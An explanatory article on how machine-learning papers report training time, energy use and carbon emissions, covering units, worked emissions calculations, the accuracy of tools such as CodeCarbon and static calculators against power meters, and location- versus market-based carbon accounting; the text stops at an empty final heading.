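# Reporting training time, energy and emissions alongside accuracy in machine-learning papers

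## What do training time, energy and emissions figures in a paper mean?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs the model on successive batches of examples, compares its output with the desired output, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. A training run is this process carried out once from start to finish, with one choice of settings. Small runs take minutes on a laptop, while the largest occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks. All runs use electricity, and generating it usually releases greenhouse gases. Papers on new models and training methods normally report accuracy or a similar measure of quality. Many now also report training time in hours, energy use in kilowatt-hours or emissions in kilograms of carbon dioxide.

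### The units

Wall-clock time is the time from the start of a run to its end. It is hard to interpret without the number of chips, because a run that takes a day on one chip may take a few hours on eight. Most training happens on GPUs (graphics processing units) or similar chips that do very many small calculations at once, so authors often multiply hours by chips and report GPU-hours. Eight GPUs working for three hours make 24 GPU-hours, and so does one GPU working for a day.

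Papers may also report the amount of arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as additions and multiplications. This number depends on the model and the data but not on the machine. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, though papers are inconsistent about this. Dividing the number of operations by the chips' rated speed usually underestimates the running time, because chips rarely reach that speed. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for Transformer (Big), a 2017 translation model that needed about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. Eight P100 GPUs, each running at its rated peak of 19 trillion operations per second, would have finished in about 29 hours. They took 84 hours because each averaged only 6.7 trillion operations per second.

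Power is the rate at which a chip draws electricity, measured in watts or kilowatts (kW). Energy is power multiplied by time, so a chip that draws one kilowatt for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh). A chip that draws more power can therefore use less energy over a whole run if it finishes early enough.

Two more quantities come from outside the computer. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. At a PUE of 1.2, each kilowatt-hour used for computing requires another 0.2 for cooling, voltage conversion and other overheads. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. It is usually given in CO2-equivalent (CO2e), the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming as the actual mix of gases. For power-station emissions, the CO2 and CO2e figures differ little. The US Environmental Protection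 Agency's *Summary Data* (2025) puts the American average at 771.5 pounds of CO2 per megawatt-hour, or 775.2 pounds of CO2e with methane and nitrous oxide included.

### From GPU-hours to kilograms

Suppose a paper reports a run of 24 hours on eight GPUs, each drawing 0.4 kW on average. Calculating the run's emissions takes four multiplications.

| Step | Calculation | Result | Source of the new number |
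|---|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 8 GPUs × 24 hours | 192 GPU-hours | Method and machine together |
| Energy of the chips | 192 GPU-hours × 0.4 kW | 76.8 kWh | Machine |
| Energy of the data centre | 76.8 kWh × PUE of 1.2 | 92.2 kWh | Building |
| Emissions on an average American grid | 92.2 kWh × 0.38 kg/kWh | 35 kg CO2e | Place |
| Emissions on a very clean grid | 92.2 kWh × 0.03 kg/kWh | 2.8 kg CO2e | Place |

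The last two rows are alternatives. The model, code and chips are the same in both, but the results differ by a factor of more than twelve.

The inputs are realistic. Ember's *United States of America*, a country profile from an energy think tank, gives 384 grams per kilowatt-hour for 2025. *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints* (Henderson, Hu and colleagues, 2020) lists around 30 grams for Quebec, which runs mostly on hydroelectric power. Most of the world lies between these two figures or above them. At the 2025 averages in the International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* (2026), the same 92.2 kWh would release about 16 kg of CO2 in the European Union, 49 kg in China and 64 kg in India.

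A PUE of 1.2 describes an efficient site. The average in the 2026 industry survey behind Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) was 1.52, or 1.36 when larger sites were given more weight. At 1.52, the example would use 117 kWh. Authors either measure the 0.4 kW from the chips during the run or copy it from a specification sheet, and the two figures can differ a good deal.

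The number of operations depends on the method, the power draw mostly on the machine, and the carbon intensity on the place and the hour. Running time depends on the method, the chip and how well the code suits the chip. Patterson and colleagues changed the factors one at a time, which shows how much each one matters. They compared Transformer (Big) with the Evolved Transformer (Medium), a later design that reaches the same accuracy with fewer operations, on P100 GPUs and on Google's own TPU v2 chips. Every row below is for eight chips, and the emissions figures exclude any credit for clean energy that Google buys.

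| Model | Chip | Data centre | Operations | Hours | Energy (kWh) | CO2e (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Big) | P100 | US average | 1.61 × 10¹⁹ | 84 | 316 | 136 |
| Transformer (Big) | P100 | Google, Iowa | 1.61 × 10¹⁹ | 84 | 221 | 106 |
| Evolved Transformer | P100 | Google, Iowa | 1.03 × 10¹⁹ | 77 | 185 | 88 |
| Transformer (Big) | TPU v2 | Google, Iowa | 1.61 × 10¹⁹ | 19 | 40 | 19 |
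| Evolved Transformer | TPU v2 | Google, Iowa | 1.03 × 10¹⁹ | 15 | 30 | 14 |

Moving the old model to a more efficient data center cut its energy use by 30%, but emissions fell by only 22% because the local grid in Iowa was slightly dirtier than the national average. Changing the chip cut energy use by more than 80%. The better method needed 36% fewer operations, but used only 16% less energy on the P100s and about 25% less on the TPUs. So the energy a method saves depends on the hardware, and in this case the hardware mattered far more than the method.

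### Where the practice came from

Papers have only recently begun to report carbon emissions alongside accuracy. *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning* (2026) credits the spread of this practice in language research to Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). They ran several well-known language models on their own GPUs for up to a day each and sampled the power draw of processors and memory. To estimate energy use, they multiplied the power draw by the full training times from the original papers and a PUE of 1.58. They then converted energy to emissions using the average carbon intensity of US electricity. They estimated that training the language model BERT on 64 GPUs for 79 hours used about 1,500 kWh and emitted about 650 kg of CO2e.

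Strubell and colleagues' more lasting contribution may be their case study of the computing done before a final training run. They went through the logs of one of their own projects, which produced a language-analysis model that took 120 GPU-hours to train. Over 172 days, the project launched 4,789 training jobs totaling nearly 240,000 GPU-hours, about two thousand times what the final model took. Electricity cost $5 for the final model and nearly $10,000 for the whole project.

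Strubell and colleagues' paper became famous for its estimate of 284 tonnes of CO2e for a neural architecture search (an automated hunt for a better model design). *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) later cut that estimate by a factor of 88. Strubell and colleagues asked other authors to report only the training time, the computing resources needed and how sensitive the model is to its hyperparameters (the settings a researcher chooses before training starts), not emissions.

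A month later, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, turned cost into a matter of scientific standards. They proposed efficiency as a criterion for judging research alongside accuracy, and gave the name "Red AI" to work that buys better results with more computing. In their sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, between 75% and 90% of the papers at each conference aimed mainly at accuracy. They summed up the cost of a result R in a proportionality:

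Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

Here E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the size of the training set, and H is the number of hyperparameter experiments. Doubling any of the three doubles the total computation. The formula is rough (for example, it omits the number of passes over the training data), but it explains how a model that needs little computation per example can still need a lot to develop.

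Schwartz and colleagues chose floating-point operations as their standard measure because, of the candidates they considered, only this one measures work and should give the same result in every laboratory. Carbon emissions depend on the local electricity supply, and electricity use and running time depend on the hardware. Parameter counts do not depend on the hardware, but models with similar counts can do very different amounts of work.

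The operation count has not held up well as a stand-in for energy. Henderson and colleagues ran a range of trained image classifiers 50,000 times each and measured the energy used. The operation count explained 99.9% of the variation in energy within a single family of models, but only about 8% across different designs. The test covered the use of finished models, not their training, but the likely reason for the weak link across designs applies to both. Chips also use energy to move data, and Patterson and colleagues put one access to main memory at about 6,000 times the energy of one 16-bit operation. An operation count is still useful for comparing a small and a large version of the same design.

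Henderson and colleagues thought that researchers left out energy figures partly because collecting them was a nuisance, so they built a tool to do it. A few added lines of code start a monitor that reads the power draw of processors and memory during the run, looks up the carbon intensity of the local grid, and writes out a summary. They asked for a standard statement of energy and carbon in every paper, covering all experiments, including unsuccessful ones. Their own paper ends with such a statement, which reports 24.3 kWh and 8.0 kg of CO2e. They did not want reviewers to use these figures to penalize energy-intensive research. In *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026) found that about 40% of papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading conference, reported some computational cost, but only about 1% mentioned environmental impact.

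### Three purposes, and why they need different numbers

These proposals mix three reasons for wanting training time, energy and emissions figures, and much of the confusion about such figures comes from using one number for all three purposes.

Environmental accounting measures how much greenhouse gas a piece of research released. This requires a total in kilograms for the place where the work actually happened, including tuning, crashed runs and abandoned ideas. *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* (2026), written for climate and Earth scientists, therefore tells authors to document every experimental run. In the project that Strubell and colleagues examined, reporting only the final run would have missed more than 99.9% of the GPU time.

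Someone who wants to know whether a method is efficient needs a figure that doesn't depend on where it ran. The worked example emits 35 kg on the American grid. A rival method that needs ten times as much energy but runs in Quebec would emit under 28 kg and look greener. For this reason, Henderson and colleagues ranked algorithms by energy rather than carbon on the public leaderboard they set up, and suggested using the same machine for every run. A fair comparison also needs the same target accuracy and similar tuning effort for each method.

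A reader who plans to repeat the work needs to know which chips to use, how many, how much memory and how many hours the training takes, and how many trial runs it takes to find the right settings. Energy and emissions figures don't provide this information. GPU-hours help with budgeting but don't show how many GPUs ran at once. For example, 192 GPU-hours could mean eight GPUs for a day or one GPU for eight days, and the second is possible only if the model fits in one GPU's memory. Schwartz and colleagues noted that in 2019 it was impossible to reproduce the best results of the larger version of BERT on a single GPU, however long the researcher waited. Patterson and colleagues argued for reporting training time and chip counts even if emissions fell to zero, because time costs money and cheaper training lets more people take part.

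The 284 tonnes were an estimate for a one-off architecture search, so they should be counted once, as part of that research project. Patterson and colleagues found later papers that treated the figure as the emissions from training the resulting model, which anyone might do many times. They estimate that training the model once takes 120 TPU-hours and emits 2.4 kg, after credit for Google's clean-energy purchases. As a figure for one training run, the published estimate was about 120,000 times too high, and most of that gap arose because it covered the whole search, not because of bad measurement.

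### Continual learning

Saving computation is one of the main arguments for continual learning, also called incremental or lifelong learning, which means updating a model as new data arrive without training it again from scratch. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data alone can badly damage what the model could do before. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) traces this effect back to work from 1989, but cautions that a model which performs worse has not necessarily lost the underlying knowledge. The alternative is joint retraining on all the old and new data together. Suppose that data arrive in ten equal batches and that computation grows in proportion to the data. Training once on each new batch takes ten units in total. Joint retraining after every arrival takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units, but joint retraining once at the end takes only ten, so the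 size of the saving depends heavily on which kind of retraining a paper uses for comparison. Ten units is also the minimum for continual learning, because remedies for forgetting usually add work. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists the main families of remedies: replaying stored examples from earlier data, penalising changes to parameters that matter for old tasks, and adding new capacity to the model for new tasks.

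## How is the energy of a training run measured, and how large are the errors?

Researchers find the energy of a training run in one of three ways. They multiply a chip's rated power by the running time (a static estimate), add up power readings that software takes from the chips during the run (a dynamic estimate), or plug the machine into an external meter. The results can differ widely. In *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?*, Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue (2023) trained an image model for two hours on an eight-GPU server. A static calculator gave 4.80 kWh, tracking software gave 1.69 kWh, and the meter showed 2.10 kWh.

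### Static estimates

The best-known static tool is the ML Emissions Calculator, a web form that some papers call MLCO2. The user enters the type of chip, the hours of use and the location, and the calculator multiplies the chip's thermal design power (TDP) by the hours and converts the energy to carbon. Manufacturers publish the TDP to help engineers design cooling. It is the most heat a component gives off under a steady workload, as Pathania, Bamby and colleagues (2025) explain in *Calculating Software's Energy Use and Carbon Emissions*, a survey of 21 tools. Using TDP as the power draw means assuming that the chip runs at full load throughout.

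This method needs no access to the machine, so anyone can apply it to a published paper years later, as long as the paper gives the chip type and the GPU-hours.

Chips often run well below full load. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) reports power measurements from almost 3,000 short training runs on six types of GPU. Power varied with the batch size (the number of examples processed at once) and with numerical precision. With one example per batch, the GPUs reached less than 1.3% of their rated arithmetic speed but still drew about 60% as much power as with 128, so no single power rating fits both cases. The error also depends on the chip. NVIDIA's small L4 card is rated at 72 W and has an idle floor of 64 W, so a fixed power figure for that card can't be far wrong.

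The calculator also leaves out the processor (CPU), memory, fans and power supply. This lowers the estimate, while assuming full load raises it, and the two errors sometimes cancel. Green Algorithms, another web calculator, includes the CPU and memory and lets users enter how heavily they used each chip. It assumes 100% by default, though, and few researchers will know the true figure for their GPUs.

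### Dynamic estimates

Most GPUs used for training have a built-in power sensor. On NVIDIA cards, programs read it through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) or through nvidia-smi, a command-line program built on that library. Intel processors provide energy readings through an interface called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit). Tracking software takes a reading at short intervals, multiplies each one by the length of the interval, and adds up the results:

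Energy = Σ (power at time t × length of the interval)

If three readings taken 15 seconds apart are 200, 300 and 250 W, the energy is (200 + 300 + 250) W × 15 s = 11,250 joules, or about 3.1 watt-hours (Wh).

CodeCarbon, a free Python library, is probably the most popular tracker. The main alternatives are Carbontracker and experiment-impact-tracker, which Henderson and colleagues built. All three rely on the same kinds of chip readings but differ in how they estimate what those readings miss. The table shows how they worked when Bouza Heguerte and colleagues reviewed them in 2023.

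| | CodeCarbon | Carbontracker | experiment-impact-tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default interval | 15 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| GPU | NVML | NVML | nvidia-smi, scaled to the job's share |
| CPU | RAPL | RAPL | RAPL, scaled to the job's share |
| Memory | 0.375 W per gigabyte | RAPL | RAPL, scaled to the job's share |
| Without access to RAPL | Half the CPU's rated power | Omits CPU and memory | Does not run |
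| PUE | Only for cloud providers | Multiplies by about 1.55 | Multiplies by 1.58 |

Access to RAPL usually requires administrator rights, which users of shared clusters and cloud machines seldom have. The same line of code can therefore measure CPU energy on one computer and give only a rough estimate on another. If CodeCarbon can't access RAPL and doesn't recognise the processor, it starts from a generic rating of 85 W. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues lacked the necessary rights on one partly reserved server, and CodeCarbon recorded no CPU energy there during a 77-minute run.

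Other jobs on a shared machine are another source of error, because the sensors cover a whole chip rather than one program. CodeCarbon has a "machine" mode and a "process" mode, which is meant to isolate the user's own job. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) used process mode on a server with eight H100 GPUs and reports that the resulting figures leave out the server's substantial idle draw. In tests by Bouza Heguerte and colleagues, however, the two modes gave nearly the same CPU and GPU energy. Only the memory figure changed much, from 0.37 to 0.03 kWh in the two-hour run. The software may have changed between 2023 and 2026, so a reader would need to know the version as well as the mode.

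Most of the trackers that Bouza Heguerte and colleagues tested added only around 1% to the energy used in training, and the worst added 3.5%. They also found that every epoch (one pass through the training data) took about the same energy, so researchers could track a few epochs and extrapolate, though this adds some error. In *Carbontracker* (2020), which introduced the tracker of that name, predictions from a single epoch differed from the tool's own full-run readings by 4.9% to 19.1%.

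### External meters

A meter at the socket measures the energy used by the whole machine, including the fans, disks, motherboard and losses in the power supply. It need not be expensive. *Ensembles at Any Cost?* (2026), a study of recommender systems, used a smart plug that reports cumulative energy and subtracted the reading at the start of each experiment from the reading at the end.

A meter at the wall socket can't separate one component or one job from another, so the machine should run only the training job. The meter also misses the building's cooling and power conversion, which PUE is meant to cover. Users of rented cloud machines can't attach a meter at all. Some clusters have sensors built into their nodes. Leguillier, Matrouf and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Energy and Carbon Emissions of Neural Speaker Verification Model*, used such sensors in a French supercomputer to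 measure the training energy of their speech models. The supercomputer's sensors cover more than the CPU and memory but update less often than RAPL.

A meter reading includes idle power, the electricity a machine draws when it is switched on but doing nothing. The workstation in *Ensembles at Any Cost?* drew 71.2 W at idle, or 0.7 kWh over ten hours. The eight-GPU server that Bouza Heguerte and colleagues tested drew about 745 W at idle. This accounted for 73% of the metered energy in one training run and 84% in another, so subtracting it would have cut the first run's energy figure to about a quarter. These shares are unusually high because both runs left the GPUs mostly unused.

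Some researchers subtract the power a machine draws when idle. *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, removes this baseline from its CodeCarbon readings to isolate the energy of the computation. That makes sense if the machine would have been on anyway, but if someone switched it on for the experiment, the total should include the idle power.

### Fischer's test of the estimates

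Fischer (2025) made the most direct check on popular tools in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*. He ran 30 image classifiers and 20 language models, ranging from about 2 million to 23 billion parameters, on one workstation with an Intel i9-13900K processor and an NVIDIA RTX 4090 GPU. He measured the workstation's energy use with a basic meter plugged in at the socket. The meter had no data output, so he pointed a camera at its display and wrote software to read the digits. CodeCarbon ran at the same time. He also made a static estimate using the ML Emissions Calculator's rating of 300 W for the GPU. Each image classifier ran for two minutes and each language model for fifteen, and he averaged three runs of each.

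The static estimates had errors ranging from −40% to +40%. They were too high for small models, which left the GPU partly idle, and too low for large ones. The highest draw for any model was 534 W at the socket, nearly twice the assumed 300 W. The estimates were about right for mid-sized models only because those models happened to draw close to 300 W. Assuming a rating of 400 W instead would have changed the range of errors to about −20% to +87%.

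CodeCarbon tracked the differences between models much better, but its figures were always too low, typically 20% to 30% below the meter's and often by more than 100 W. Fischer attributes the gap to parts the software can't measure, such as the power supply, cooling and peripherals.

He repeated the image tests without the GPU, and the errors were more than ten times as large for nearly all configurations. In the most extreme case, CodeCarbon's error per 1,000 images was 5,225 joules on the CPU and 12 joules on the GPU. But these are absolute errors. A CPU takes much longer to classify 1,000 images and uses more energy, so the percentage errors may have grown much less.

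The main limitation is that Fischer tested only inference (running trained models), and on only one computer. Training loads the hardware differently, and a server has different power supplies, fans and memory.

### Errors in training runs

Bouza Heguerte and colleagues measured training with seven tools on several machines, three of which had meters. The table gives their results in kilowatt-hours for the longer of two experiments, which trained a model to remove noise from images. CodeCarbon ran in machine mode, and Carbontracker's figures exclude PUE.

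| Machine | Meter | ML Emissions Calculator | CodeCarbon | Carbontracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server, 8 V100 GPUs | 2.10 | 4.80 | 1.69 | 1.35 |
| Server, 3 TITAN Xp GPUs | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Personal computer, 1 TITAN V GPU | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

CodeCarbon's estimates were 80% to 95% of the metered energy, and Carbontracker's were 64% to 90%. In the shorter experiment, which took about a minute, CodeCarbon's estimates were 85% to 102%, but two of the three meters updated only once a minute, so those comparisons are weak.

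The static calculator's estimates were 8% and 13% too high on the two smaller machines and 129% too high on the largest. On the largest, it assumed that all eight GPUs ran at full power, but their utilisation averaged only 14%. The estimate for the three-GPU server was close partly by luck. GPU utilisation there averaged 35%, but the calculator also left out parts of the machine, which offset most of the overestimate.

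Carbontracker's total for the largest server also matched the meter by coincidence. The tool multiplied its figure of 1.35 kWh by PUE and reported 2.09 kWh, almost exactly the meter's 2.10. But PUE accounts for the building's overheads, which the meter did not measure, so the two totals alone make the tool look more accurate than it was.

Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, tested a newer server with four H100 GPUs, using a calibrated laboratory meter on its power supplies. They studied neural architecture search, where training every candidate design takes a lot of computation. Researchers therefore often test search methods on benchmarks that predict each design's accuracy and energy use from past training runs. Errors in the energy readings behind a benchmark affect every search that uses it.

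CodeCarbon's energy figure was 10.3% below the meter's. (In *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), Eimler, Erle and colleagues attribute a shortfall of about 20% to this study, but that figure is closer to Fischer's result.) The gap was this small only because two large errors nearly cancelled. CodeCarbon's formula of 3 W per 8 gigabytes gave 750 W for the server's 2,000 gigabytes of memory, which actually drew 12 W. The software also missed roughly 800 W used by parts without readable sensors. With a correct memory figure, its shortfall would have been about 740 W larger. The 10.3% is therefore weak evidence of how accurate CodeCarbon would be on a server with less memory.

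Kocher and colleagues propose replacing the memory formula with a measurement of the power draw that the software misses. An administrator can take this measurement from the server's management controller, once at idle and once under a heavy test load, to get a lower and an upper bound. This method cut the largest error from 10.3% to 8.9%. Calibrating with a test load closer to the real workload cut it to 6.6%.

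A study of the energy-aware benchmark EA-HAS-Bench recommends that designers of such benchmarks provide reliable power readings, models that range from light to heavy GPU use, and energy figures that cover the whole machine. EA-HAS-Bench did poorly on the range of models, which drew only 146 to 305 W from a GPU capable of 800 W.

EA-HAS-Bench's published code called nvidia-smi ten times a second to measure power. Kocher and colleagues trained 500 randomly chosen designs this way and found that 39% of epochs returned ten readings or fewer, although those epochs lasted 11.8 seconds on average and should have returned more than a hundred. These epochs falsely appeared to use little power. The correlation with a power meter was only 0.64 for single epochs, but 0.99 for full training runs. Reading NVML directly raised the single-epoch correlation to 0.99. This matters for architecture search because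 many methods judge a design after only a few epochs.

### How often the GPU's sensor looks

Even with the right software, the readings depend on how the GPU's power sensor works, which NVIDIA documents only briefly. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the sensors on more than 70 GPUs. They wrote a program that switches a GPU between high and low power in a regular pattern, and compared the pattern with nvidia-smi's output. For GPUs they could physically reach, they also placed a meter taking 5,000 readings a second between the power supply and the card.

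On the A100, nvidia-smi updates its power reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading covers only the last 25, so power use during the other 75 doesn't affect it. The H100's "instant" reading works the same way, and the older V100 and P100 cover 10 of every 20 milliseconds. When Yang and colleagues ran the same 325-millisecond program four times on an A100, nvidia-smi showed power draws ranging from 80 to 200 W. Other recent cards cover the whole interval but by default report an average over the past second, so a short program's reading partly reflects what the GPU was doing before the program started.

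The power readings are also inaccurate. NVIDIA states an accuracy of ±5 W, but Yang and colleagues found errors of roughly ±5%, which is 35 W on a 700 W GPU. The likely cause is variation in the small resistors used to measure current. On any one card, the error is a nearly constant percentage of the power, so comparing two programs on that card is fairly safe. But two cards of the same model can err in opposite directions, so their readings could differ by about 10% on identical work.

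Yang and colleagues recommend the following steps for measuring a short program:

1. Run it at least 32 times in a row, or for at least five seconds.
2. On GPUs that sample only part of the time, insert eight short pauses so that the sensor catches different parts of the work.
3. Repeat the whole trial four times, with random delays between trials.
4. Discard the readings from the start, while the reported power is still rising, and shift the rest to correct for the sensor's delay.

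On nine test programs, this cut the average energy error from 39.27% to 4.89%. Almost all of the remaining error was in the power level the sensor reported.

The 39% figure comes from running each program once, and several were very short, so it shouldn't be applied to a training run that lasts hours. Over thousands of training steps, the sampled 25 milliseconds fall on different parts of the work, and most of the sampling error should average out. The 0.99 correlation for full runs in the study by Kocher and colleagues fits this. The risk of a large error is greater when researchers measure a few batches and scale the result up to a full run.

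Papers differ in how they measure GPU energy. *Can Adjusting Hyperparameters Lead to Green Deep Learning* (2026) takes its GPU figures from nvidia-smi, read once a second. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) instead reads NVML's running total of energy at the start and end of each test, because one-second averages blur short events. Temperature can also bias results, since a hot chip draws more power for the same work. The *Kareus* (2026) paper, which presents a system for reducing training energy, therefore measures each piece of work for five seconds and lets the GPU cool for another five before the next.

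### When the errors change a ranking

CodeCarbon's underestimate mostly doesn't matter when comparing methods with large differences in energy use on one machine, but it can reverse the order of methods that are closer together. Researchers who use the tool often argue that comparisons are unaffected. *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (2026) cites Fischer's 20–30% shortfall and argues that conclusions about relative efficiency hold because the deviation is consistent. But if one reading can be 20% low and another 30% low, a method that uses up to 14% more energy can appear to use less. For example, true values of 100 and 110 kWh could be reported as 80 and 77.

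The shortfall is also not a fixed percentage. Much of it comes from parts that draw a fairly steady number of watts, so it grows with running time and flatters slow methods. A test by Bouza Heguerte and colleagues shows the effect. They trained the same model with three batch sizes on the eight-GPU server:

| Batch size | Time (minutes) | CodeCarbon (Wh) | Meter (Wh) | Average power missed (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
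| 32 | 25.9 | 252 | 391 | 322 |
| 64 | 16.5 | 184 | 280 | 350 |
| 128 | 10.5 | 246 | 320 | 423 |

CodeCarbon ranked the three runs correctly. But the meter showed the slowest run using 22% more energy than the fastest, while CodeCarbon showed only 2% more. It could have ranked a slightly different pair of runs in the wrong order.

Mixing measurement methods is riskier. Suppose two papers each train a model for ten hours on the same type of workstation, with a GPU rated at 300 W. The whole machine draws an average of 250 W with method A and 320 W with method B. Assume dynamic estimates are 25% too low.

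| How the authors got the figures | Method A (kWh) | Method B (kWh) | Apparently cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter for both | 2.5 | 3.2 | A |
| Dynamic estimate for both | 1.9 | 2.4 | A |
| Static estimate for both | 3.0 | 3.0 | Neither |
| Static for A, dynamic for B | 3.0 | 2.4 | B |

Method B uses 28% more energy, but a reader comparing the two published figures would think it uses 20% less. Both errors in the last row are well within the ranges that Fischer found. The third row also shows that static estimates for the same hardware differ only with running time, so they can't detect a method that saves energy by drawing less power.

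Two dynamic tools can also disagree. *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* takes some energy figures from CodeCarbon and others from Bench360. Both tools read the same GPU counter, so their GPU figures are comparable, but they model CPU and memory energy differently, and the researchers had not checked the two models against each other.

### What authors need to state

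An energy figure is usable only if readers can tell what it covers. Authors should give:

- The method, with the name, version and settings of any tool. For CodeCarbon, the settings include the tracking mode and the interval, and authors should check whether the CPU figure came from RAPL or from a rating.
- The components included, and whether each figure is a reading or a formula. The amount of memory installed matters too, since it can add hundreds of watts to a CodeCarbon estimate.
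- Whether idle power is in the total, and whether other jobs were running on the machine.
- Whether the total includes PUE, and at what value. Published descriptions of CodeCarbon conflict here: Kocher and colleagues include PUE in its formula, while Eimler and colleagues treat it as leaving PUE out on local machines. At the industry average of 1.52, PUE adds more to a figure than most of the measurement errors above take away.
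- The number of runs and the spread between them.
- The chip type, number of chips and hours, so that others can work out a static estimate and compare like with like.

Precise wording also helps. In the abstract of *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), Fischetti promises "joules at the socket", which suggests readings from a wall meter, but the methods section defines the measure as GPU energy only.

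Energy use can vary between runs, so the number of runs matters. In the results of Leguillier and colleagues, an 18-layer network took 63 kWh to train and a 34-layer network of the same family took 46 kWh, though a smaller network would normally need less. The table gives one energy figure per model and no spread, so a reader can't tell whether the smaller network really uses more energy or whether something unusual happened during that run. Fischetti measured how much results vary by chance. Alongside the method and the baseline, he trained a third version, designed to be statistically identical to the baseline, with eight random seeds. The ratio of training steps between this version and the baseline should have been one, but it typically varied by 3% to 6%, depending on the batch size. The same check would work for energy, and any claimed saving smaller than the variation it found could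 be noise.

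## How is energy turned into a carbon figure, and what does the figure leave out?

Authors convert energy into emissions by multiplying it by a carbon intensity, but they have to choose which one to use, because a single run can have several. Patterson and colleagues include a run of Transformer (Big) that used 40 kWh on Google's own chips in Iowa. Its emissions come to 19 kg, 3.2 kg or zero, depending on how one counts the clean energy that Google buys.

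| Electricity counted | Carbon intensity (kg/kWh) | Emissions (kg CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| The local grid's mix | 0.478 | 19 |
| The same, less clean energy Google bought on that grid for the same hours | 0.080 | 3.2 |
| The same, less clean energy Google bought anywhere during the year | 0 | 0 |

### Local grid or purchased energy

Accountants call the first figure location-based and the last one market-based. A market-based figure includes credit for a company's clean-energy contracts and certificates. Each certificate stands for one megawatt-hour of renewable generation, which the company can count against a megawatt-hour of its own use. Under the usual rules, a company can cancel out power it used in Georgia in July with clean power from Montana in November. The middle row uses Google's stricter internal method, which counts only clean energy on the same grid in the same hour as the power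 used.

The choice between the location-based and market-based methods can decide whether a large model's reported emissions are thousands of tonnes or zero. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card (the fact sheet that comes with a model), covers a family of three language models from 2024. It reports that training them emitted 11,390 tonnes of CO2e by the location-based method and 0 tonnes by the market-based method. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, accounts for 8,930 of those tonnes. The market-based figure is zero because Meta's policy since 2020 has been to match all its electricity use with renewable energy, so it would be zero for a model of any size. A copy of the Llama 4 card at ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' documents, gives 1,999 tonnes by the location-based method and again 0 by the market-based method, so the difference between the two families appears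 only in the location-based figures.

A company deserves the credit if its purchases reduce emissions, for example by paying for wind farms that nobody would otherwise have built. Purchases that only transfer the title to power from an old dam don't reduce emissions. Patterson and colleagues argue that Google's long-term contracts help get new projects built, because a guaranteed income makes them easier to finance. That is plausible, but a reader can't check it from a model card. The location-based figure is safer for comparisons, and a paper that gives a market-based figure should include it too.

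### Which hour, and which power station

Most authors use the yearly average carbon intensity of the country's or region's grid. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia (2023), in *Counting Carbon*, did this for 95 models whose training details they collected from researchers. But a grid's energy mix changes over the day. At Google's site in Chile, the carbon-free share in 2020 was high from 6 a.m. to 8 p.m. and low at night, while Iowa has strong winds around the clock. A monthly or yearly average should introduce little error for a run that lasts weeks, because the run covers many days and nights, but it could be far off for a run of a few hours.

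The carbon figure also depends on the year. Patterson and colleagues use average American emissions of 0.488 kg per kilowatt-hour for 2017 and 0.429 for 2020, so a researcher who repeated a 2017 experiment exactly in 2020 would have reported 12% lower emissions.

Researchers also have to choose between average and marginal intensity. The average divides a grid's total emissions by all the electricity it delivers, while the marginal intensity counts only the power stations that respond to extra demand. Suppose dams supply 80% of a grid's electricity with almost no emissions, and gas plants supply the rest at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. The average is then about 80 grams per kilowatt-hour. But if the dams are running at full capacity, any extra electricity comes from gas, and the marginal intensity is 400 grams. On a coal-heavy grid that is throwing away surplus wind power, the marginal intensity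 can be close to zero.

Average figures suit an inventory, because the emissions assigned to all users add up to the grid's actual total. For decisions such as whether to run another experiment or delay it until more wind power is available, marginal figures are more appropriate. They are harder to obtain because nobody can directly observe which power station responded to a particular job. Published training figures normally use averages.

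The distinction affects the common advice to train where the grid is clean. Reviewers of Patterson and colleagues' work objected that moving a job to a clean data centre just pushes other work to a dirtier one. Patterson's team replied that data centres have idle capacity and that demand for clean power funds new wind and solar farms. Both arguments are about the effects of extra demand, which an average intensity doesn't measure.

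Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, point out that sudden swings in a cluster's power use can also add to emissions. During one of their training runs, average GPU power fell from over 600 W to just over 100 W whenever the software saved a copy of the model. When a large cluster's demand suddenly jumps, the grid needs plants that can start quickly, and these mostly burn fossil fuels. The researchers did not estimate how much this adds.

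### Why carbon can't rank algorithms

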